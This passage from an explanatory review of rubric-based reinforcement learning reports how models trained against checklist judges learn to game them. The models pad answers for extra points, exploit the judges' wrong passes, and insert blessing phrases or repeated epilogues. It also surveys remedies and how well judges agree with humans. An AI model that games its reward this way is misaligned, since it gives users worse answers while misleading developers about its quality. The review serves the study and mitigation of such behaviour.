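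With grouped criteria, the medical model's appropriateness score was 36.8 instead of 26.0, and its score on the criteria for each question rose to 35.0. It answered the message about the baby in 5,277 characters and met both criteria. But 36.8 is well below the untrained model's 54.1. Points still add up across groups, so the model earns more points by saying more.

Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score was simpler and worked about as well, with appropriateness reaching 36.7. Gunjal and colleagues had also got better results from an overall score.

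The researchers also filled a gap in every checklist by adding a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with ordinary addition and from 36.8 to 43.1 with grouping. Some improvement was to be expected, because the test measures nearly the same thing as the new criterion. Still, leaving out criteria and combining scores by addition both seem to matter, and a developer can address both.

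Supervised fine-tuning did better than any of these methods, scoring 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model. The example answers came from a public collection that kept the best of six answers by checklist score. A checklist can evidently help choose examples even when it is a poor reward to train against, and the bank could use its own checklist to choose among past replies.

### Leaving out criteria at random

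In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) still add up the scores for each criterion, but they leave out some criteria at random at each training step so that a model can't rely on the same easy points. They score all answers to a question on the same reduced list to keep the scores comparable.

The researchers trained Qwen models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results on other questions. They also tested dropout, which leaves out some of the checklist criteria during training. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o mini rose to 72%. Leaving out about half of the criteria raised the average score from Claude late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it, as the science score still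 fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Leaving out 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none.

The biggest medical gain was 3.0 points, for a medium-sized model that scored 26.2% with dropout and 23.2% without. But Yang and colleagues ran the model with dropout twice, and the other run scored 23.1%, slightly below the score without dropout. The improvement in science is more convincing because it appeared at all three model sizes, though each of those results comes from a single run.

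Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both check for an apology and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried leaving out similar criteria together, which improved the score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain came from the medium-sized medical model again, and in the earlier pair of runs the grouped version scored 1.1 points lower. Neither version can add a criterion that is missing from the checklist.

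### Charging for unnecessary sentences

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, attack the padding directly. Their reward combines recall, $C$, the weighted share of the checklist that an answer covers, with precision, $P$, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

The developer sets $\beta$ to decide how much recall counts relative to precision. If a reply meets every criterion but only half of its sentences are necessary and correct, $C$ is 1 and $P$ is 0.5. With $\beta$ at 1, the reward is 0.67 instead of 1.

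When trained with the ordinary reward, the model beat its untrained version in 10.6% of medical comparisons. Training with the new reward raised this to 68.0%. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. These are the largest improvements of any remedy here, though the test and the reward favor some of the same qualities. Ryu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare the answers and gave it Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which favor concision and accuracy.

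The bank would have to adapt this method, which ignores greetings and counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion. "We're sorry your card hasn't arrived" would therefore lower the reward unless the checklist included an apology, and the model might learn to leave out the sentences that make a reply sound human.

### How well model judges match people

Developers who rely on model judges can point out that human graders disagree too. As on HealthBench, a model judge in *PRBench* (2025) agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. On 101 professional tasks, o4-mini's average kappa with two experts was 0.60, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.59. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel of three models against medical and scientific experts using macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies passes and failures. The models scored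 between 79 and 81 out of 100, in the range reported for human graders. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), however, model judges fell at least 12 points short of the best agreement between people.

This is a good reason to trust the panel's reading of a criterion, but a weaker reason to use a judge as a reward. In the same test of medical criteria, the weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2, yet in training the weak judge produced about seven times as many wrong passes. The experts had graded ordinary answers, not answers from a model trained to satisfy that judge. Training makes the judge's mistakes more common because it rewards answers that benefit from them.

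Model judges also match people less well on subjective criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), they agreed with experts 78% to 84% of the time on whether a research plan met its requirements, but only 50% to 66% on whether its execution was clear. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with people on answers in Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.36, the same as people's. The correlation between judges and people was only 0.21, or 58% of the human level, compared with 88% of the human level on whether an answer met checkable requirements. Adding judges did not help, because the average moved towards the judges' shared view rather than people's. The gap may be smaller in English, which models usually handle better.

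*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric's wording could make model judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people.

So in the Scale AI results, agreement among three models is weaker evidence about overall quality than about whether an answer contains a particular fact. No people compared the trained and untrained models' answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Two models compared scientific answers from before and after training, without using a checklist. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers 90.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 1.2%. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model's answers, GPT-5.6-luna 93.6% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 65.7%, so the evidence that training made answers worse is stronger there.

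### From medicine to tone

Mahmoud and colleagues studied only medicine and science, so applying their findings to a brand's voice is an inference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also covers dialogue and creative or practical writing, using a general measure of whether an answer is focused and suits the request. Training with ordinary checklists lowered this score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why the writing score rose.

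Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, also found that checklists can help with writing. Fixed checklists raised a model's average score for video scripts from 63.7 to 72.0 out of 100. When every current script fully met a criterion, they tried replacing it with a check for a flaw they saw in some of those scripts. This raised the score by another 3.8 points, and people who compared the scripts blind also preferred the results. Once every reply used plain words, the bank could likewise replace that criterion with one against whatever now sounded wrong.

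Padding can still appear in creative work when a model is trained on a reward model instead of a checklist. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes such training leading to stories of more than 2,500 words with repeated epilogues. The paper's penalties also cover dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of tone in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a bonus for phrases of blessing to an otherwise ordinary checklist reward, and the model learned to use such phrases when answering health questions. Its HealthBench score was 42.8 before training and 43.2 after, while a model trained without the bonus reached 47.4, so the bonus removed most of the benefit of training. The bonus had no such effect on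 instruction-following tasks, perhaps because the model rarely produced a blessing there for training to reward.

A bank's model could easily end a reply with a kind wish, and a judge that scored such endings higher could turn them into a habit, as OpenAI's reward did with mentions of goblins. Before training, the bank could test for this bias by adding "We wish you all the best" to a hundred finished replies and checking whether the judge's scores rise.
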